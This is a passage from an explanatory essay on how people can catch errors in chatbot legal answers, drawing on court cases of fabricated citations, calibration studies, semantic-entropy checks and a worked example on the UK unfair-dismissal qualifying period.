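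### What knowing the subject adds

The calculation with the harbour lawyer was based on the assumption that knowing the subject helps a reader notice errors much more than anything on the page does. The experiments support this, but only for a particular kind of knowledge.

Steyvers and colleagues found no evidence that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were better at judging a model's answers. They asked participants how well they would do on similar questions in each topic. For GPT-3.5's answers, people who expected to get more than half right had an AUROC of 0.600, and the rest had 0.579, a difference too small to show an effect. The study found no effect for PaLM 2 either.

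Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve each problem before showing them the model's answer. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time. The figure was 47% both for those who thought they might solve the problem with more time and for those who said they could not solve it. People who said they knew the solution had to write it down first, which gave them something to compare with the model's answer.

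These results are consistent if noticing an error depends on knowing the particular fact. A reader who feels comfortable with physics can still miss a wrong answer to a particular physics question, just as a lawyer with years of practice in family law can miss a wrong article number if they have never memorised the numbers. The gap in the second study may exaggerate the benefit of knowing, since the problems people said they knew were probably easier and the groups were small. People who half knew a subject did no better than those who knew nothing about it, so a general sense of a field may not be enough to catch errors.

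None of these experiments gave the same wrong answers to specialists and beginners. The lawyers in Schneiders and colleagues' study wrote advice but did not judge the chatbot's. A direct test would have both groups judge the same legal answers without looking anything up. Some answers would cite invented articles, and others would misstate real ones. The lawyers' advantage would probably depend heavily on how well known the statute is.

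### Who noticed the error in recorded cases

In the best-known legal case, *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline over an injury on a flight. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. As Schneiders and colleagues recount, the court also complained that false cases waste the time of judges and opponents.

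Mata's lawyers were experienced, but their firm worked mainly in New York's state courts, and the brief concerned an international treaty on air travel, which was outside their usual work. The invented decisions looked real, so the fabrication went unnoticed until someone with a reason to doubt them searched for them.

Jake Moffatt, the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, learned of the chatbot's error when he asked the airline for a refund. He had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died, and it told him that he could travel first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Air Canada argued that he could have read the page, but the British Columbia tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The tribunal ordered the airline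 to compensate him in 2024.

Staff at Air Canada could see the mistake at once because they knew the policy. Moffatt did not know it, and the answer came from the company's own chatbot. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. Moffatt would have had the same difficulty noticing the error in either case.

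Governments have missed errors too. South Africa published a draft national AI policy and withdrew it in 2026 because its reference list included sources that do not exist. The people who approved it had evidently not looked the references up. A false reference is easy to expose, but only if the reader checks it instead of taking it as a sign that the author has done the research.

In the United States, congressional offices have sent AI-drafted bills to the lawyers who prepare legislation for members of the House. These lawyers have the relevant background, and checking drafts is their job. If they find a reference to a repealed section and correct it, the public will probably never hear of it. The amendment summary that contained the words "Claude responded" became public because anyone could recognise the pasted reply without knowing whether anything in it was wrong.

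In *Mata* and *Moffatt*, the person who received the answer did not discover the error by reading it. The opponent's lawyers and the airline's staff found it by comparing the answer with something else. Software that flags possible errors could do part of that comparison for people who have no opponent or policy expert to do it.

### Why recorded cases give no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. A case normally qualifies if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. An allegation by the other side is not normally enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and he describes this as a judgment call.

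Charlotin had identified 1,352 cases by April 2026. According to Vaquill, a company that writes about legal risks from AI, his page listed 2,184 on 12 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. This 62% increase in about six months could mean that more people were filing fabricated citations, that more judges and opponents were looking for them, or that Charlotin was finding a larger share of the decisions.

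A case has to pass through several steps to reach the list:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with fabricated material × share in which someone notices × share in which a court mentions it in a decision × share that Charlotin finds

Only the number of recorded cases is known. Suppose there were a million AI-assisted filings and 2,000 recorded cases. If 20% of the filings contained fabricated material, one in a hundred of those would have reached the database. If only 1% did, one in five would have. Both rates fit the same 2,000 cases, so the count alone is not enough to estimate how often filings contain fabricated material. Charlotin states that his database does not cover all fake citations or all AI use in court filings.

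Errors that are easy to prove, such as citations of invented decisions, are also more likely to appear on the list. If a brief misdescribes a real decision, the judge may treat this as a weak argument rather than a hallucination. Invented sources therefore probably make up a larger share of the recorded cases than of all errors in court filings.

Riana Pfefferkorn analysed the database for a centre at Stanford Law School and found that self-represented litigants accounted for most of the American cases (quoted in Willison, 2025). She points out that many people cannot afford a lawyer and turn to free or cheap AI tools instead.

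*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that people without lawyers are worse at noticing false citations because they are the least able to check an answer and may trust it more when it agrees with a mistaken idea of the law that they already held. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it, and the database can't be used to test it without a base rate. The paper reports that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one self-represented party, compared with about three quarters of cases in state courts, which hear most civil cases. A list made up mostly of self-represented litigants would therefore be striking if it came from federal courts but unremarkable if it came from state courts. Self-represented litigants may also use chatbots differently from lawyers, who can look up a citation in a paid database before they file it.

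The chance of discovery also depends on whether the other side has a lawyer. A lawyer opposing a self-represented litigant has the training and a motive to check each citation, and is likely to do so. When neither side has a lawyer, it may be up to the judge's staff to catch a false citation. Lawyers do not always catch their own errors, and hallucinated material was still turning up in filings by prominent American firms in April 2026.

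To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of court filings, including those nobody has complained about. Even then, they would find only errors that reach a court. A tenant who drops a valid claim because a chatbot told her the deadline had passed never files anything, so no opponent or judge will discover the mistake and no database will record it.

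## How an answer can be checked without knowing the subject

Most people who get a legal answer from a chatbot have no opposing lawyer to look up the citations. They can do much of that work themselves, because the text of the law is public and comparing it with the chatbot's answer takes no legal training. Making sure they have the right text is harder.

### Checking a rule on unfair dismissal

Suppose a shop worker in Leeds loses her job on 30 November 2026, after 14 months, and asks a chatbot whether she can claim unfair dismissal. It says she can, because section 108 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 requires one year of continuous employment. The section exists and covers this subject, but the period is two years, so she normally has no claim. The period was one year from 1999 to 2012.

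She can start by rewording the question so that it doesn't assume the rule exists. If she asks "How does the one-year rule in section 108 work?", the model may explain a rule that isn't there. It is better to ask whether an employee in England must have worked for a minimum period before claiming and, if so, which law sets it. Anyone can reword a question like this, and the PhantomBench results suggest that it catches some invented provisions. Rewording won't help if the model has learned an outdated rule and gives it unprompted.

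She then asks for the section number and its exact words. A model can invent a quotation, so asking doesn't catch an error by itself, but it gives her a sentence to compare with the official text. A paraphrase such as "You need a year's service" is harder to check because it might loosely summarize many different rules.

She should look for that text on legislation.gov.uk, the British government's website for legislation, and find the Act by its title instead of following the chatbot's link. The contents page lists section 108, "Qualifying period of employment", in the part on unfair dismissal. Under that section, an employee has no right to claim unless she has been "continuously employed for a period of not less than two years". The chatbot's quotation had "one year", so she has found the error. This step catches invented sections, misquotations and most wrong numbers, and it requires only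 patience. But she has to read more than the heading. Section 155 has the same heading and concerns redundancy payments, so someone who only glanced at the contents page could think a wrong citation to it was correct.

She would have missed the error if a search engine had taken her to an old copy. *Qualifying period of employment* (2011), an official page, has "one year", as in the chatbot's quotation. The site labels many old copies. The September 2013 version has a notice that it "has been superseded", and the 1996 text has a notice that it is the original version. Both have "two years", because later amendments changed other parts of the section or changed the period and then changed it back. So a "superseded" notice is a reason to look for the newer text, but it does not show that the particular rule has changed.

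The newest copy needs checking too. A notice on one copy of the contents page stated that the Act included all changes known to be in force up to 6 June 2026, but warned that the site's editors may not have applied every change. The site lists the changes still to be applied only with the latest or prospective version, according to a note on its page for *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 108*.

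One of those changes cuts the period to six months from 1 January 2027, as the government's page *Unfair dismissal rights* explains. Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) identifies the regulations that fix the date. The new period applies if the "effective date of termination", defined in section 97, is on or after that day. For an employee dismissed with notice, this is normally the day the notice runs out. If the shop worker's notice had ended in January instead of November, her 14 months would have been enough.

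A chatbot could also have told her that she was protected from her first day at work. The government originally proposed this in a bill that would have repealed section 108. As James Hand recounts on the UK Labour Law Blog (2026), opposition from business groups and in the House of Lords led to a compromise that kept the section and reduced the period to six months. Anyone who checked the first version of the bill on an official website would have found the repeal. Confirming the version and date catches both this error and the outdated answer, but it takes more skill than the earlier steps because she has to know which date counts.

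Finally, she reads the definitions and exceptions nearby. Subsection (3) lists dismissals with no qualifying period, including some connected with pregnancy, health and safety, or a shop worker's refusal to work on Sundays. If she lost her job for refusing Sunday shifts, she may be able to claim after all. Hand counts more than 30 amendments to section 108 since 1996. About a tenth concern the length of the period and nearly all the rest concern the exceptions, so the exceptions are where an old copy or a model's memory is most likely to be wrong.

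This step catches answers that state the general rule correctly but apply it to the wrong person. It also takes the most skill, because some exceptions, such as those for zero-hours workers, are in other legislation rather than in the section itself. An exception may also protect an employee less than it seems to. An employee dismissed for her political opinions needs no qualifying period, but the tribunal still has to decide whether the employer acted reasonably. A reader who suspects that an exception covers her has good reason to ask a union or an advice service.

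### Asking the model how sure it is

A chatbot can overestimate its chance of being right, so asking how confident it is makes for a much quicker check but an unreliable one. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on yes-or-no reasoning problems, which they generated with an algorithm so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. All five models overestimated their chance of being right, by 20 to 60 percentage points. People who answered a sample of the same questions expected to get 70% right and got 66%.

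The models' stated confidence was somewhat informative. For GPT-4o and o1, when stated confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 25. At full confidence these models were right roughly 80% to 86% of the time, so at a stated 90% they would have been right only about 55% to 61% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so a user who took "90% sure" at face value would treat an answer not much better than a guess as safe.

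Results from 2026 are better but still mixed. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) published their plan in advance, then gave 11 models six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When predicting a person's age at death to within a year, for example, their average confidence was 34%, while the real chance of being right was about 10%. The likely explanation is that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. If so, a model's confidence will be most inflated on questions about obscure statutes, where the user most needs a warning.

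ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. One that guesses among four options and always states 25% averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was badly overconfident when recalling particular words from well-known books, a task much like quoting a statute.

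One volunteer took the same test, with internet access and one minute per question, and scored 0.105. A single person's result is weak evidence for comparing models with people. The score also improves when a model knows more answers, so it does not measure only calibration.

A chatbot's stated confidence may be more useful for ranking answers than for accepting them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometry. They found it highly overconfident, but it usually gave higher probabilities to the problems it solved than to the ones it didn't (AUROC 0.714). A user could ask for a percentage beside each claim and check the lowest ones first. The highest ones still need checking, since Alrajeh's models were nearly as confident in fabricated citations as in correct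 answers.

### Asking again

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turns this into a measurement. Software asks the model the same question ten times with some randomness. It then sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "two years" and "24 months" form one group despite the different words. A second language model can make this judgment. The last step is to calculate how widely the answers are spread:

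SE = −Σ p · ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the groups. This is the simpler of the method's two versions. The other also uses the model's token probabilities and performs about equally well.

Suppose the shop worker's chatbot answers ten times how long an employee must have worked before she can claim:

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
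|---|---|---|
| 5 "two years", 3 "one year", 2 "six months" | 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 | 1.03 |
| 9 "two years", 1 "one year" | 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 "two years" | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| 10 "one year" | 1 × 0 | 0 |

The score in the first row is a clear warning, but the last two rows have the same score even though one answer is right and the other is wrong. The score measures only whether the answers agree with each other, and a model that learned the old rule from many documents may repeat it every time.

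In tests on trivia, science and arithmetic questions with older open models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers. A similar measure that counted each different wording as a separate answer scored 0.69. Grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. In one example, a model dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others. The software put these in separate groups because a year does not imply a day, and so it flagged a correct answer. The same problem could occur with legal questions if some answers state a rule's conditions and others leave them out.

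In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, detects errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further attempts all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones. Asking again is therefore likely to expose a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

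A user can do a rough version of this by hand by asking the same question again in a new chat each time, so that the model does not see its earlier answer. She knows that at least one answer is wrong if they differ, but she learns much less if they agree.

### Asking another model

A second model may not share the mistakes that the first one makes consistently. In one comparison by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen 2.5 14B made consistently. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong option. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

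The two results measure different things. The 9.6% includes questions that the second model answered correctly or inconsistently, while the second study counts only questions that both models got wrong. The forced choice also makes agreement easier, since questions on one of the tests had only three wrong options.

The difference matters to a user who sees two chatbots agree. Suppose the first gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the second agrees with 60 of those answers. If the second also repeats 3 of the first's 30 errors, the two agree 63 times and are right in 95% of those cases. If it repeats 15, they agree 75 times and are right in 80%. A model from another company is probably the better choice for the second chatbot, because the study found more agreement on errors between models from the same developer. Neither study tested models on statutes, where old copies of the same law could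 mislead both models.

### Software that looks up citations and compares claims

Developers could take over part of the checking. The simplest tool would find every legal citation in an answer, look each one up in an official database and flag any that do not exist. This would have caught the invented Article 1300 of China's Civil Code before the user saw it. Ideally the tool would also display the text in force on the relevant date, which would have shown the shop worker "two years" beside the chatbot's "one year".

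If a tool marked section 108 as existing but did not show its text, the mark would be accurate and would still mislead her. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models answering from memory, and only about half of the provisions the models cited were correct. The rest either did not exist or were the wrong provision, and looking up the number would catch only the non-existent ones. A reader who trusts the mark may check the remaining citations less carefully than she would have without it.

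A more ambitious tool compares each claim with the source. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests this with 3,396 short claims, each about what one of 85 decisions of New York's highest court held or described. The decision supports the claim in a quarter of cases, contradicts it in half, and does neither in the remaining quarter. Seven models read the full decisions and sorted the claims into these groups.

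The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was right 97% of the time, and five of the others reached at least 90%. But all seven were better at detecting contradicted claims than claims with no basis. On average, they marked 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims with no basis. The hardest kind of claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cites. The models judged 72% of these correctly on average, but Llama 3.3 70B judged only 24% correctly.

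Suppose half of the claims in a set of answers are supported by the cited text and half have no basis in it. At these average rates, the software would mark 57 of every 100 claims as supported, and 8 of the 57 would be unsupported. A reader who accepted only those 57 would accept 8 unsupported claims instead of 50, but couldn't tell which 8 they were.

The 97% may be too high, because the model with the top score also seems to have written the test's claims, which could make them easier for it to sort. The claims concern court decisions, so the figures may differ for statutes.

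Some of the mistakes happened because the models relied on their own knowledge instead of the text. One claim said an appeal concerned someone who left the scene of an accident that caused injury. The decision identifies the traffic law only by its number. That law does cover the offence, and most of the models marked the claim as supported. This does no harm to a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true. But a model that relies on memory might also approve an old rule that the new text no longer contains.

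Comparison software also depends on having the right source. If it compared the chatbot's answer with the 2011 copy of section 108, it would correctly report that the source supports "one year". The source's version and date therefore need checking whether the software or the shop worker makes the comparison.

### Showing uncertainty to the reader

A developer could show how doubtful claims are instead of removing the doubtful ones. Sun and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. People answered a question, gave their confidence, and could then revise both. Before revising, some saw only a model's answer, some also saw the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither.

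Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by about 6 to 7 points, and also seeing its confidence did not significantly raise accuracy further. People's overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90% did not improve people's accuracy but still made them surer of themselves.

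People relied too much on the models' confidence number, which was far too high. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers lower their confidence when an explanation begins "I am not sure", so a warning can work if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

A developer could correct the chatbot's stated confidence before showing it. If tests show that the chatbot is right 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, it could display 60%. But a correction based on well-documented laws would probably leave the number too high for obscure ones, since overconfidence grows with difficulty. The developer would have to test the chatbot on obscure laws as well, which means paying someone to establish the right answers.

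### What checking costs

A system that declines to answer whenever its attempts disagree will also withhold some correct answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 20 of its 30 errors vary between attempts while the other 10 stay the same. A rule based on semantic entropy might block 16 of the varying errors and 10 of the correct answers. The model would then answer 74 questions and get 60 right, raising its accuracy from 70% to 81%. Asking again would not reveal 10 of the 14 remaining errors. A developer whose tests reward abstention would accept this tradeoff more readily than one whose tests count only correct answers.

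The method also takes many times more computing, because the model must answer ten times and another model must compare the results. For a long answer, software has to split the text into separate claims and question the model about each one. Looking up citations takes much less computing, with only one database query per citation.

For a person, the main difficulty is the time checking takes. The shop worker needed the contents page, the section, its date, the pending changes and the exceptions to check a single sentence. Few people will do that for every sentence in a long reply, and in the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, most people never opened a link. The shop worker can save time by checking only the claims that would change what she does. She needs to check the time limit for going to a tribunal, which is in section 111, first, because it keeps running while she checks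 everything else. She can leave the chatbot's paragraph on compensation until she knows whether she can claim.
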